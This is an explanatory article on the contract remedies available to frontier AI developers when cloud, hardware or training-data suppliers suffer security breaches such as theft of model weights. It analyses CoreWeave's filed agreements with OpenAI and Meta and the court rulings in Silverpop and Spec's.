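# Contract remedies for security breaches by AI compute and data suppliers

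## Who supplies frontier AI developers, and what does a breach of contract entitle them to?

Companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, rent computers, buy chips and servers, and commission training data from other companies. They typically do so under a master services agreement, a standing contract that sets the terms for all later orders. These dealings put valuable secrets within a supplier's reach. The most valuable are the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. If a supplier's security fails, the contract largely determines whether the developer can recover money, withhold payment, end the contract, or ask a court to intervene.

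### The suppliers and what they can reach

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model providers and used a language model to extract business ties from more than 13,000 public documents. The resulting network has about 9,700 organisations. It includes cloud operators such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, chip companies such as Nvidia and AMD, and firms such as Scale AI and Mercor that source and label training data. Many companies hold several roles. A cloud operator may compete with its customers by training its own models. It may also invest in them, as Amazon did when it agreed in 2023 to put up to $4 billion into Anthropic, a developer that uses its cloud. Public documents leave out private deals, so the map is a better guide to who supplies whom than to the contract terms.

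Of a developer's suppliers, cloud operators have the closest access to model weights. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that frontier models run on tens of thousands of specialised chips, which many developers rent because of the upfront cost of buying them. In ordinary operation, the operator sees little more than billing records and basic technical data on how the hardware is running. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to distinguish training a model from everyday use and to measure the computing consumed, but not to learn what data went into a training run. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), however, counts rogue administrators with full system privileges among the main threats, since they can read a machine's memory and extract weights or the prompts that the developer's customers type in.

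Confidential computing is a partial defence that encrypts memory during processing and gives the customer proof of which code is running. Major cloud providers and chip makers now offer it, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), but *LLMs in Cloud* reports that very large models easily exceed the protected memory and slow down badly. Training clusters also save checkpoints so that they can restart interrupted runs, and each checkpoint is another portable copy of the model's weights, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026).

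Attackers can breach a hosted AI platform without an insider's help. A minor misconfiguration can give them a foothold for reaching the model's weights, and with enough access they could alter the training data or the model itself, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). Some data centres lease space to several companies, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that an intruder in one of these could plant a spying device near the machines. Developers who host their own models avoid some of these risks, though an internal compromise can do the same damage.

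A chip or server maker normally holds none of the developer's data, but its products process all of it. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank study that drew on 21 security experts, describes attackers who tamper with hardware, or even with cables and cooling equipment, before installation. Firmware, the built-in software that controls a device, adds to the risk because every accelerator, network card and switch has its own, which the buyer has to trust. A compromise at the maker may therefore expose nothing when it happens and surface much later, in a machine that another company operates.

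Training-data firms hold a different mix of sensitive information. They recruit people to write, label and grade examples, and these workers' instructions can show what a developer wants its model to learn and how it judges the answers. A leak can therefore reveal training methods even though the firm has no access to the model's weights. The firm also holds its workers' names, contact details and payment records, so a breach can also harm people who may have no contract with the developer. One breach can affect several competing developers at once. Cen and colleagues' dataset lists Scale AI as having prepared training data for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Mercor, another training-data firm, has suffered a breach.

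### Who has to secure what

A cloud company has not necessarily broken its contract when someone steals model weights from machines it rents out, because cloud companies divide security work with their customers. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for everything from the physical building up to the host operating system and the virtualisation layer, the software that divides one machine among several customers. A customer who rents basic computing has to update its own operating system, secure its applications, configure the firewall, choose the encryption and decide who gets access. The *Shared Responsibility Model* of CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, divides the work in much the same way. CoreWeave's guide for customers adds that the company does not protect the data inside a customer's storage, and accesses that data only as critical operations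 require.

The division of security duties between a cloud provider and its customer depends on the type of service. *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024), from the US National Security Agency (NSA), explains that a customer who rents infrastructure must secure the operating system and applications, while a customer who buys finished software mainly configures it, manages access and protects its data. Developers who train large models often rent infrastructure, so they have more to secure than buyers of finished software. The NSA also observes that customers often overestimate the provider's duties and usually cannot test the underlying infrastructure themselves, so they depend on reports from outside assessors.

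The developer is responsible if a thief tricks one of its engineers into giving up a password and uses it to copy the checkpoints, while the operator is responsible if a rogue administrator reads the weights from memory. Responsibility for tampered firmware is harder to assign, because the operator runs the machine but another company built it. The developer would have to prove which of these happened, but the operator keeps many of the records that would show it.

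Security certificates give developers limited assurance. The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, with the needs of data centres that train frontier models. It found that the standards' designers did not have AI training in mind, and that the field has no common vocabulary for events such as the theft of weights. A supplier could hold every certificate its contract requires and still protect stored model checkpoints poorly. A developer's remedies therefore depend heavily on how the contract defines a security incident, and on whether the supplier promised a result or only reasonable precautions.

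### The basic remedies

A developer that shows a breach is ordinarily entitled to damages. *Damages* (2024), an instruction for Massachusetts juries, gives the usual American rule that the injured party should end up "in as good a position" as if the other side had fully performed. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US law reprinted in Open Casebook's *Breach*, calls this the expectation interest. It also recognises two other measures: repaying what the buyer spent in reliance on the contract, and returning the benefit the supplier gained from it. Under the Massachusetts instruction, the buyer must prove that the breach caused the loss and prove the amount with reasonable certainty, though not mathematical precision.

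Lawyers distinguish direct from consequential loss. Direct loss flows naturally from the breach. Consequential loss follows from the buyer's particular circumstances, and the supplier must compensate for it only if it was foreseeable when the parties made the contract. In the instruction's example, a manufacturer fails to deliver dolls to a department store. The store's direct loss is the money it paid for the missing dolls, and its consequential loss is the profit it forgoes while it has none to sell. The boundary is not firm, since the instruction treats the extra cost of buying dolls elsewhere as consequential, whereas the Uniform Commercial Code, the statute that governs sales of goods in nearly every US state, lists that cost separately from consequential loss. The classification can greatly affect how much the buyer recovers, because contracts often exclude consequential loss.

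The parties can change these default rules in other ways. A liability cap limits how much one side must pay, and a super-cap sets a higher limit for named risks such as data breaches. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses or third-party claims against it. For instance, if a developer's customers sue over leaked prompts, an indemnity may let the developer recover its costs from its cloud operator.

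Some clauses compensate the developer without requiring it to prove its loss. A liquidated damages clause fixes the compensation for a breach in advance, but under the penalty rule, courts refuse to enforce a sum that is out of proportion to the interest it protects. A service credit reduces the bill when a service misses a measured target, usually uptime. Copying the model weights without causing downtime does not trigger an uptime credit.

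Where the contract allows it, a developer can also suspend the service, so that no further data reaches the supplier until the supplier has repaired the fault. The developer can generally terminate the contract only after a serious breach, and can normally still claim for past losses after doing so. A court can also order the supplier to keep a promise, or forbid it to use or pass on what it holds. Courts tend to make such orders only when money would be an inadequate remedy, and an order against the supplier would not stop a thief who cannot be found from using what was stolen.

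These remedies serve different aims. Damages and indemnities mainly compensate the developer. Suspension, termination and court orders mainly stop further harm, although none of them can retrieve a copy that has already been taken. Deterrence works before a breach, through what a supplier expects to pay if it neglects security, and that amount need not match the developer's loss. A clause can serve one aim and fail another. For example, a small but certain fee cut may make a supplier more careful while covering almost none of the developer's loss.

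How much deterrence suppliers need is debatable. Heim and colleagues note that large cloud operators already spend heavily on security because their business depends on keeping clients' data safe. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that set them up believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards, and used penalties and the loss of benefits to change firms' incentives. Those regimes bind companies through regulation or industry rules, so they are only an analogy for a privately negotiated contract clause.

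Sanctions are also limited because they can only induce a supplier to take precautions within its power. Beyond that point, they only move the loss from one company to another. Research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) indicates that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and that some defences, such as secure hardware supply chains, would likely take years to build.

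### Why stolen weights fit the rules badly

Unlike a store that never receives the dolls it ordered, a developer whose weights a thief has copied still has the weights, and it may also have received all the computing it paid for. Under the Massachusetts instruction, damages for defective performance are the difference between the value promised and the value received. On a narrow reading, that is the difference in value between secure and insecure computing, which could be a small fraction of the harm. The larger losses are in lost business, but the developer must show that those were foreseeable, and the contract very often excludes them.

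Stolen weights have no obvious price either. IAPS puts the investment behind frontier weights at hundreds of millions of dollars, but a developer whose weights are copied does not have to spend that money again. Lost profits depend on the thief, because a rival that sells access to the copied model takes customers away, while an intelligence service that studies it in secret may take none. A model also loses value as better ones appear.

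The estimated value of a stolen model can depend heavily on the assumptions. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a scenario in which the computing used for training levels off at roughly the scale of GPT-4, while the computing used to run models grows a hundredfold. The thief would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which has been falling about fourfold a year, and would still face the far larger expense of running it. This thought experiment measures the thief's gain, whereas a court would ask about the owner's loss, but an expert witness for the supplier could still use it to argue for lower damages.

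Much of the harm from a stolen model may fall on people outside the contract. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push developers towards safe use. They could also run the model without its safeguards. Damages for breach of contract measure the buyer's loss, so they exclude harm to third parties unless the developer becomes liable for it, in which case the developer can try to recover that amount from the supplier. IAPS concludes that firms which do not bear the full cost of a breach are likely to spend too little on preventing one.

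### An invented contract

In this example, a developer pays a cloud operator $1 billion a year in fees, of which the operator keeps 10 per cent, or $100 million, as profit. The operator's machines hold weights whose theft would cost the developer $5 billion. These figures and the terms in the table are invented.

| Remedy after a theft | Most the developer could receive | Share of its loss |
|---|---|---|
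| Damages with no cap, loss fully proved | $5 billion | 100% |
| Damages capped at one year's fees | $1 billion | 20% |
| Fee cut equal to the operator's profit for the year | $100 million | 2% |
| Service credit of 10% of one month's bill | about $8.3 million | about 0.2% |

A cap on liability affects deterrence as well as compensation. On the same numbers, a safeguard that cost $30 million a year and lowered the yearly chance of theft from 2 per cent to 1 per cent would spare the developer an expected loss of $50 million a year, so it would be worth buying. With liability capped at $1 billion, however, it would save the operator only $10 million a year in expected payments, and an operator that considered nothing else would leave it out. Unlimited liability would correct the incentive, but a single theft would then cost the operator fifty years of profit, and it might well refuse to sign.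 The developer could instead write the safeguard into the contract and pay the $30 million itself, provided it could check that the operator had installed it.

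## What do cloud contracts with AI developers say about security breaches?

Cloud operators and AI developers usually keep their contracts private, but CoreWeave has disclosed some of its own in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, covers "bare metal" computing, in which OpenAI rents whole machines and runs its own software on them. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, signed in December 2023 and filed in 2025, covers a wider range of services. Both agreements require CoreWeave to report many more kinds of incident than it would have to pay for.

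OpenAI has at least one other contract with CoreWeave besides the filed agreement. A loan document published by Boardroom Alpha refers to a master services agreement dated 7 March 2025, three days before CoreWeave (2025) announced a deal with OpenAI worth up to $11.9 billion. The security terms of that earlier agreement may differ from those in the filed one.

### What counts as a security incident

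Under the OpenAI agreement, a security incident occurs if CoreWeave loses OpenAI's confidential information or an unauthorised party gains access to it, "irrespective of cause". The only exception is a loss that OpenAI caused by breaching the agreement. A break-in at a subcontractor's facility linked to OpenAI's information also counts, even if the intruder takes nothing. CoreWeave must therefore report the incident and help to deal with it even if OpenAI cannot show that CoreWeave was careless.

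Model weights probably fall within this definition, though the drafting leaves some doubt. The definition covers information that one company discloses to the other, or that the other obtains by inspection or observation. OpenAI may not be disclosing its weights to a company that it forbids to look at them. However, the damages clause refers to OpenAI's stored data leaking through a breach of confidentiality, which makes sense only if stored data can be confidential. The Meta agreement avoids this doubt by expressly listing stored data as confidential information.

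The definition of a security breach in Meta's contract with CoreWeave covers any unauthorised or accidental loss, destruction, use or disclosure of confidential information, and any unauthorised access to it. If CoreWeave's safeguards fail but nobody can show that an intruder accessed any data, the failure counts only if privacy and security laws treat it as a breach, and many of those laws are about personal data. The definition might therefore not cover an intrusion into the machines holding Meta's weights if the intruder left no sign of having read them.

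### What CoreWeave must do to prevent one

A security incident is not in itself a breach of CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI. The contract requires CoreWeave to use safeguards at least as rigorous as those it applies to its own data, meet the minimum standards in an exhibit, and keep up with recognised industry standards for comparable cloud services, such as SOC 2. CoreWeave guarantees that it and its subcontractors will comply with these duties, which the contract calls the Security Standards, but it disclaims any wider guarantee that data will be secure. OpenAI therefore has no claim for breach of the Security Standards if an attacker defeats every required precaution.

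The content of those standards therefore matters, but the exhibit, which is the most specific part, is missing from the filing. Unless the exhibit fills the gaps that general certificates such as SOC 2 leave, CoreWeave could comply fully and still protect OpenAI's checkpoints poorly.

Under its contract with CoreWeave, OpenAI is solely responsible for securing its own software environment and data, except to the extent that CoreWeave or a subcontractor caused a security incident by breaching the Security Standards. If a thief uses a stolen OpenAI password, OpenAI bears the loss unless it can trace the theft to a breach of those standards. Meta has less protection because its agreement makes it solely responsible for any unauthorised access to its account, with no such exception.

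OpenAI can ask for stricter security, but the request counts as an order for a new feature under the contract. CoreWeave must supply the feature unless doing so is technologically or commercially impracticable, but the companies must first sign an order that sets the price. OpenAI pays CoreWeave's cost plus a margin, calculated in much the same way as the margin on other services. If CoreWeave declines and OpenAI disagrees, they have ten days to meet and discuss an alternative.

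The developer in the invented contract could buy its $30 million safeguard this way. With a mark-up of 10 per cent, also an invented figure, it would pay $33 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $50 million. The arrangement lets CoreWeave profit from extra security that a customer orders, but gives it little reason to install any unasked. A safeguard bought this way might also fall outside the contract's definition of the Security Standards, and its failure might then be covered by liability terms less generous to the buyer. OpenAI could avoid this by stating in the order that the new safeguard is part of the standards.

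Meta has less leverage over new features, because CoreWeave "may choose" whether to provide them. CoreWeave does promise to provide an environment that meets industry practice, to encrypt data in storage and in transit, and not to materially decrease the security of the service. If it breaks the last promise, Meta can only terminate the agreement and recover prepaid fees. To claim damages, Meta would have to rely on the other security clauses.

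### Notice, evidence and testing

CoreWeave redacted the deadline for reporting incidents to its customer in its agreements with both OpenAI and Meta. It must notify OpenAI without undue delay after becoming aware of an incident. It must notify Meta immediately after discovering one, and no later than a redacted deadline or the one in data protection law, whichever comes first. OpenAI must report incidents that affect CoreWeave within 72 hours, a deadline that is not redacted.

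Neither of CoreWeave's deadlines starts until CoreWeave knows what has happened, so slow detection can delay the warning without breaching the notice clause. OpenAI's agreement partly addresses this by separately requiring CoreWeave to monitor its systems for break-ins and suspicious activity. If a theft went undetected for a long time, that might show that CoreWeave had neglected this duty.

After an incident, CoreWeave must preserve all related records for OpenAI, cooperate fully in the investigation and carry out a plan to prevent a recurrence. These duties could decide a lawsuit because they cover the logs OpenAI would need as proof. Reporting an incident does not count as admitting fault unless CoreWeave expressly accepts fault in the report.

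Meta can demand from CoreWeave all information relating to an incident, and the help it needs to meet its duties under data protection law. CoreWeave needs Meta's approval before telling anyone else about the incident, unless data protection law requires a statement. The main text contains no express duty to preserve evidence. Meta's clause suits a leak of users' personal data, where the urgent task is informing regulators and the people affected. It is less useful for a theft of model weights, where Meta would mainly want to know how the thief got in and what was taken.

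OpenAI may also test CoreWeave's defences by scanning its systems and trying to break into them. It must promptly give CoreWeave the results, most of which become CoreWeave's confidential information, limiting what OpenAI can do with them. If a test takes the service offline, the lost time does not count as downtime. This right partly addresses the NSA's concern that customers usually cannot test the infrastructure they rent. OpenAI can also ask for information about the standards CoreWeave follows, but nothing in the main text lets it audit CoreWeave by inspecting a data centre or sending in an assessor.

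The main text of the Meta agreement contains no right to test or audit. The security exhibits, which CoreWeave left out of both filings, may give either customer more rights.

### Who can cut off whom

Among the visible contract terms, Meta's give it the strongest power to limit harm quickly. Meta can restrict, suspend or end CoreWeave's access to any or all of its data if it reasonably determines that CoreWeave has violated the agreement, or if CoreWeave does not reasonably cooperate with requests for information about its privacy and security practices. Meta can do this without a court ruling and without first giving CoreWeave time to fix the fault.

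Using this power would be expensive. Meta's data sits on CoreWeave's machines, so Meta would have to move the data or withdraw the decryption keys. The machines could then no longer train on the data, but the clause does not release Meta from its fees, so Meta would pay for idle capacity while it investigated. The power is most useful where Meta can isolate one set of data, such as the checkpoints of its newest model, and keep working with the rest.

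The main text of the OpenAI agreement gives OpenAI no equivalent power. It mentions that the Security Standards provide for suspension at OpenAI's request, but the details are in the missing exhibit. During most suspensions under the main text, OpenAI owes nothing for services that CoreWeave fails to perform. It is unclear whether OpenAI would also be excused from paying during a suspension it requested.

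The agreements differ even more over CoreWeave's right to suspend service. CoreWeave can suspend Meta's service at its sole discretion to protect its network, and it owes Meta nothing if it does. It can suspend OpenAI's service only for a few listed reasons, such as a legal order, an agreed outage, an event beyond its control or an unpaid bill, and protecting the network is not one of them. This gives OpenAI more continuity, which matters in a training run that lasts for months, but CoreWeave might need OpenAI's consent before shutting down machines to contain an intruder.

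Both agreements forbid the customer to withhold or offset what it owes, so a developer that believes CoreWeave owes it damages for a security failure must generally pay the bill and then claim the money back. OpenAI has slightly more leeway, because CoreWeave cannot suspend its service over fees that OpenAI disputes in good faith.

### Who pays for the loss

The negotiated agreements give the customer more protection than CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022), the public terms for customers who have not negotiated their own contract. The table compares the clauses that matter most after a theft.

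| | OpenAI agreement | Meta agreement | CoreWeave's public terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability cap | Amount redacted | Amount redacted | Payments over the previous 12 months |
| Cap for security failures | Separate cap, amount redacted | Separate cap, amount redacted | The same 12-month cap |
| Breach of confidentiality | No cap | No cap, but a security or privacy breach does not count | The same 12-month cap |
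| Consequential loss | Excluded, with exceptions that include breach of confidentiality | Excluded in the visible text | Excluded |
| Third-party claims after a security incident | CoreWeave indemnifies OpenAI to the extent that it caused the incident by breaching the Security Standards | No indemnity for security incidents | No indemnity from CoreWeave |

For OpenAI, the value of a claim over stolen weights depends heavily on which promise CoreWeave broke. If the theft breaches only the Security Standards, the separate cap applies and OpenAI cannot recover lost revenue or other consequential loss of its own. If the theft also breaches confidentiality, no cap applies and OpenAI can recover those losses. The agreement also classes damage from a leak of stored data as direct loss when a breach of confidentiality caused it. Using the invented contract's figures, OpenAI could then claim the whole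 $5 billion if it could prove the loss.

OpenAI could reasonably argue for the more generous reading. The confidentiality clause requires CoreWeave to protect OpenAI's information against access by third parties, with at least the care it gives its own most important secrets. A security failure that lets a thief copy the weights could easily breach that duty as well. CoreWeave would answer that the parties agreed to a special cap for security failures, which would be nearly pointless if it did not apply to leaks. OpenAI could reply that the cap would still cover attacks that destroy data or disable machines without revealing anything.

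CoreWeave's agreement with Meta rules out this argument by providing that a breach of the privacy or security sections is not a breach of confidentiality, so the security cap applies. Its agreement with OpenAI, signed seventeen months later, does not contain this wording. That omission helps OpenAI, although a court might give little weight to wording from a contract with a different customer.

The exclusion clause would also make Meta's losses harder to recover, because it rules out claims for lost profits, lost revenue, lost goodwill and "cover", the extra cost of buying a replacement service elsewhere. The visible exceptions lift the cap for some claims but leave this exclusion in place. Under another clause, CoreWeave is not "in any way" liable for Meta's stored data. Read literally, that clause would leave little liability for the security cap to limit after a theft of weights, so a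 court would have to reconcile the two.

The liability cap in OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct by either company or any subcontractor, so OpenAI might also be able to recover more than the cap if a rogue CoreWeave administrator stole from it. CoreWeave could object that an employee who steals from a customer is acting against the company, so the misconduct is not CoreWeave's own. The Meta agreement has no visible exception for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

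OpenAI's agreement also lists some costs as direct loss to avoid later disputes about whether they qualify. They include government fines, the cost of notifying individuals and agencies, and up to a year of credit monitoring for the people affected. These costs are typical of personal data leaks. A theft of model weights may involve none of them, so OpenAI would have to rely on the more general wording about leaked data.

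If third parties sue OpenAI over a security incident, CoreWeave must defend OpenAI to the extent that CoreWeave's breach of the Security Standards caused the incident. If both companies were at fault, they divide the liability in proportion to their fault. CoreWeave normally controls the defence, which could be awkward for OpenAI when the case is about CoreWeave's failings. However, CoreWeave cannot settle unless OpenAI is fully released from liability.

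CoreWeave accepted a broader duty in an agreement with an unnamed customer, promising to cover third-party claims over any security incident except to the extent that the customer, its users or its representatives caused it. The difference matters most when investigators never discover how the attacker got in, because the unnamed customer would still have its indemnity, while OpenAI would struggle to rely on the part of its indemnity written for security incidents. Meta's indemnity covers claims that the service infringes someone's intellectual property or contractual rights, and does not mention security.

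New York law governs both the OpenAI and the Meta agreements, and any lawsuit must be filed in the courts of New York County. OpenAI and CoreWeave also waived their right to a jury, so a judge would decide what their caps and exclusions mean.

### How uptime credits work

Both negotiated agreements refer to service levels in exhibits that CoreWeave did not file. CoreWeave's public terms show how such a scheme can work. CoreWeave counts the minutes in a month when a customer's computing had no outside connection or could not reach its stored data. It then calculates:

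monthly uptime = (minutes in the month − minutes of downtime) ÷ minutes in the month

In a 30-day month of 43,200 minutes, an outage of 432 minutes, or a little over seven hours, gives an uptime of 99 per cent. If uptime falls below the target, the customer has ten days to claim a credit and must send server logs that show the fault. Interruptions shorter than a minute, maintenance announced in advance and faults beyond CoreWeave's reasonable control do not count. The credit reduces a later bill, and total credits for a month cannot exceed half of that month's charge.

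The customer gets no credit for a theft that causes no downtime. If CoreWeave takes the machines offline to stop the thief, however, the outage might produce a credit, and the supplier would in effect pay for containing the breach rather than for allowing it. The largest possible credit is half a month's charge. On the invented contract's bill of $1 billion a year, that is about $41.7 million, or 0.8 per cent of the $5 billion loss.

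Credits are the customer's only remedy when CoreWeave misses its uptime target, but that rule alone does not prevent a separate claim over a security failure. Other parts of the public terms make such a claim difficult. CoreWeave provides the service "as is", does not guarantee that it will be secure, and limits its liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. The customer must also indemnify CoreWeave against claims that arise from the customer's data or use of the service.

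### Leaving after a breach

OpenAI and Meta can each terminate if CoreWeave commits a material breach and does not cure it within a redacted number of days after written notice. OpenAI may have to wait longer if CoreWeave has started to repair the problem, is using its best efforts, and can finish within a further redacted period.

These clauses work well for a fault that the supplier can fix, such as an unpatched server, but less well for a completed theft. CoreWeave could argue that closing the gap the thief used cures the breach, while the developer could argue that nothing cures it because the stolen weights are no longer secret. Even if the developer is right, the visible text of both agreements doesn't let it terminate immediately, so it would have to wait out the notice period.

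After terminating, Meta is entitled to a refund of prepaid fees for the rest of the term. The OpenAI agreement includes a transition period in which CoreWeave keeps running the service and OpenAI keeps paying for it. OpenAI can ask for a shorter period, which would matter if it no longer trusted the machines.

The meaning of "material breach" matters even more in some larger deals. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with AWS by April 2036 and can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* describes a $31.4 billion commitment to Microsoft that Anthropic can cancel only for an "uncured material breach". If Microsoft repaired a security fault in time, Anthropic might have no right to leave, even if its model weights had already been stolen. By contrast, Anthropic's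 agreements with xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, are largely cancellable on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could leave xAI after a theft without proving who was at fault, although its data might remain exposed during the notice period.

### Does any payment depend on the severity of a breach?

The visible text of the two negotiated agreements and CoreWeave's public terms contain no severity-scaled fee reduction, which is a clause that cuts the supplier's pay by a larger share for a more serious security failure. Uptime credits depend on how long an outage lasts, and the division of liability in OpenAI's indemnity depends on who caused the incident. Damages increase with the harm, but the developer can recover only the losses it can prove, up to the cap.

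The Meta agreement does use a severity scale for another purpose. The scale has four levels of impact on the service, which the missing service-level exhibit defines. In the main text, these levels determine only how much notice CoreWeave should try to give before it changes or removes a feature. CoreWeave and its customers are therefore already used to grading technical problems by severity, but the available text doesn't link any payment to the severity of a security failure.

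These texts do not rule out such a clause in cloud contracts. BamSEC's *CoreWeave Inc*, a list of the company's filed contracts, includes four documents titled as master services agreements. It does not name the customers, so some may be additional agreements and others may be copies. If a contract does have a scaled fee cut, it could well be in the missing exhibits on service levels and security standards.

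The redactions hide the numbers that a developer would most want to compare. The cap for security failures in each agreement is presumably a super-cap, but outsiders cannot confirm that it is higher than the general cap, because CoreWeave redacted both. In the invented contract, raising the cap from one year's fees to three years' fees would increase the developer's maximum recovery from 20 to 60 per cent of its loss. The redacted periods for giving notice could be hours or weeks, and the redacted cure periods determine how long a developer must stay with a supplier that it no longer trusts.

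Some redactions may hide whole rules as well as numbers. In the Meta agreement, one redaction immediately follows the sentence that lifts the cap for breaches of confidentiality and for indemnities, and it could easily contain another exception. The individual orders that OpenAI and Meta place under their agreements take priority over the main text if the two conflict, so an order could include a fee cut for security failures and override the ban on withholding payment.

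## How much of the loss can a developer recover in damages?

A developer that sues a supplier over stolen weights must show that the supplier had a duty to protect the weights, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused the loss. The developer must also show that any consequential loss was foreseeable when the companies signed the contract, and prove the amount. The contract's exclusions may then rule out whole categories of loss, and its cap limits recovery for the rest.

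### What a promise of reasonable safeguards requires

A supplier's duty to protect a developer's security usually has to come from the contract. Many US states apply an economic loss rule, which generally stops a company that has lost only money from suing in negligence over a duty that its contract created. A developer therefore can't count on negligence law for protections that its contract lacks.

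If a supplier promises "reasonable" safeguards, a court would compare its precautions with those of a careful company in the same business at the time. A supplier that had installed every available update may have kept this promise even if a thief stole the weights through a flaw that nobody knew about. A promise that no unauthorised person will obtain the weights is much stricter, because the theft itself would break it. CoreWeave disclaims any guarantee of that kind in its agreement with OpenAI.

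Even obvious weaknesses may not be enough to show that safeguards were unreasonable. In 2010, hackers broke into Silverpop, a company that sent marketing emails for about 1,500 customers, and accessed the information of 110 of them. One was Leading Market Technologies (LMT), which had stored the email addresses of 495,591 users of its software on Silverpop's system. The dispute ended with *Silverpop Systems, Inc. v. Leading Market Technologies, Inc.* (2016), in which the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, adopted a lower court's ruling for Silverpop.

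LMT identified several deficiencies in Silverpop's system for detecting intruders, but its negligence claim failed because it offered no evidence of what companies in that industry ordinarily do, so the court had no standard for judging Silverpop's conduct. The court added that the economic loss rule would have defeated the claim anyway, since Silverpop's duty to protect the list came from the contract.

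A developer relying on a clause that promises reasonable safeguards would probably need the same kind of evidence. That could be hard to find, because the widely used security standards were not designed for AI training. The developer's case would be easier if the contract listed specific measures, such as encrypting every checkpoint or requiring two people to approve any export of weights. It would then have to prove only that the supplier skipped one of them. But a supplier could follow the whole list and still miss a danger nobody had thought of, so a careful developer would ask for both the list and the general promise.

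### Causation, foreseeability and amount

The developer must show that the supplier's particular failure caused its loss. If a supplier failed to install an important update on a server, but the thief got in with a password stolen from the developer, the missing update did not cause the loss.

The evidence may also leave doubt about whether a theft took place. Silverpop could see that the hackers had created export files, but it could not confirm that those files had left its system. It argued that LMT could not prove its loss or what caused it. The court did not have to decide that issue because LMT's contract claim failed on another ground. A developer could face the same problem if it could prove from the logs that an intruder had reached its checkpoints but not that the intruder had copied them.

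A developer should find it easier to show that its loss was foreseeable to a cloud operator, which knows it is renting machines to a company that trains frontier models. A maker of network switches may know much less about what a fault in its product could expose. The developer can strengthen its position by recording in the contract what the supplier will hold and roughly what a leak could cost.

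The amount of the loss is hard to establish because stolen weights have no obvious market price. The supplier can also object to paying for losses that the developer could reasonably have avoided. If the developer took three weeks to cancel a login that it knew the thief was using, the supplier would have a good argument against paying for what the thief took in those weeks.

### Is the value of stolen information a consequential loss?

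LMT sought damages for the sale value of its list, which it said had fallen to zero because no reasonable business would buy a list that hackers had seen. The court assumed that this was true and that Silverpop had a duty to keep the list confidential. It still ruled that the loss was consequential, and the contract excluded consequential loss.

The court defined direct damages as compensation for "the value of the very performance promised". LMT had bought an email marketing service and had to hand over its list to use it, but keeping the list safe was not the purpose of the agreement. LMT's direct loss would therefore have been the value of the marketing service, such as the price it had paid. The fall in the list's value was a further loss, which arose only from a breach of the confidentiality clause.

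One clause of LMT's contract excluded consequential loss. The next capped Silverpop's liability at the fees of the previous twelve months, except for breaches of confidentiality. LMT thought that this exception covered its claim, but the court held that it lifted only the cap. Silverpop's liability for a breach of confidentiality therefore had no upper limit, but LMT still could not recover consequential loss, which was the only loss it was claiming.

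LMT also argued that the exclusion had expired with the agreement, but the court held that terms governing remedies normally outlast a contract, and that LMT's rights were in any case fixed when the breach happened. A similar exclusion would probably still bind a developer that terminates its contract after a theft.

A cloud operator could use the same reasoning to argue that it sold the developer computing and that looking after the weights was incidental. The developer has a better answer than LMT had, because its contract may also cover storage, encryption and access controls, so it can argue that safekeeping was part of what it bought. The ruling leaves room for this argument because it relied on the purpose of LMT's agreement. However, the operator could still reply that the value of safe storage is the price of storage, which is far less than the weights are worth.

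The wording of the exceptions may matter more than any of this. The visible text of Meta's agreement with CoreWeave has the same weakness as LMT's contract, but OpenAI's agreement removes both the cap and the exclusion for a breach of confidentiality.

*Silverpop* is not binding on other courts. It applied Georgia law, and the Eleventh Circuit did not publish it as a precedent. New York law governs both CoreWeave agreements, but a New York judge might well start from the same definition of direct damages, because *Silverpop* took it from a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York.

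The exclusion defeated everything that LMT claimed for breach of contract, but the opinion states that the contract allowed direct damages. Commentators have sometimes described the result too broadly. For example, Data Protection Report's *Recent case highlights the dangers of consequential damage waivers in IT contracts* (2016), a law firm blog article, summarised the ruling as barring all damages from the data breach. In a later dispute over a sale of goods, the Eleventh Circuit (2025) overturned a judgment because the limitation clause barred only consequential, incidental and similar damages, and the buyer could still pursue the rest. A developer facing an exclusion clause should therefore work out which of its losses are direct before giving up on the claim.

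### Charges passed down after a card breach

A developer may be unable to recover even the costs it has to pay to other people, which come with invoices and so may look easier to recover than a fall in the value of its weights. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected a claim for such costs in *Spec's Family Partners v. First Data Merchant Servs* (Judge Cook, 2019). Spec's, a chain of Texas liquor stores, used First Data to process card payments, and attackers installed malware on the stores' payment network in 2012 and 2013. Here the customer had the weak security, so First Data, which lost money as a result, was in the position that a developer would occupy.

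The cost passed down a chain of contracts. Banks reimbursed defrauded cardholders and replaced their cards. Visa and Mastercard then charged Citicorp, the bank that connected Spec's to the card system, to cover those costs. Citicorp passed the charges on to First Data, which tried to recover them from Spec's.

The breach was fairly easy to prove, because an investigation found that Spec's had not met the card industry's security standard. First Data also had an indemnity covering "any and all" losses from a material breach of the agreement or a violation of the card companies' rules. But the same section of the contract excluded consequential loss from either side's liability "of any kind". The court held that this exclusion also applied to the indemnity, and that the card companies' charges were consequential loss.

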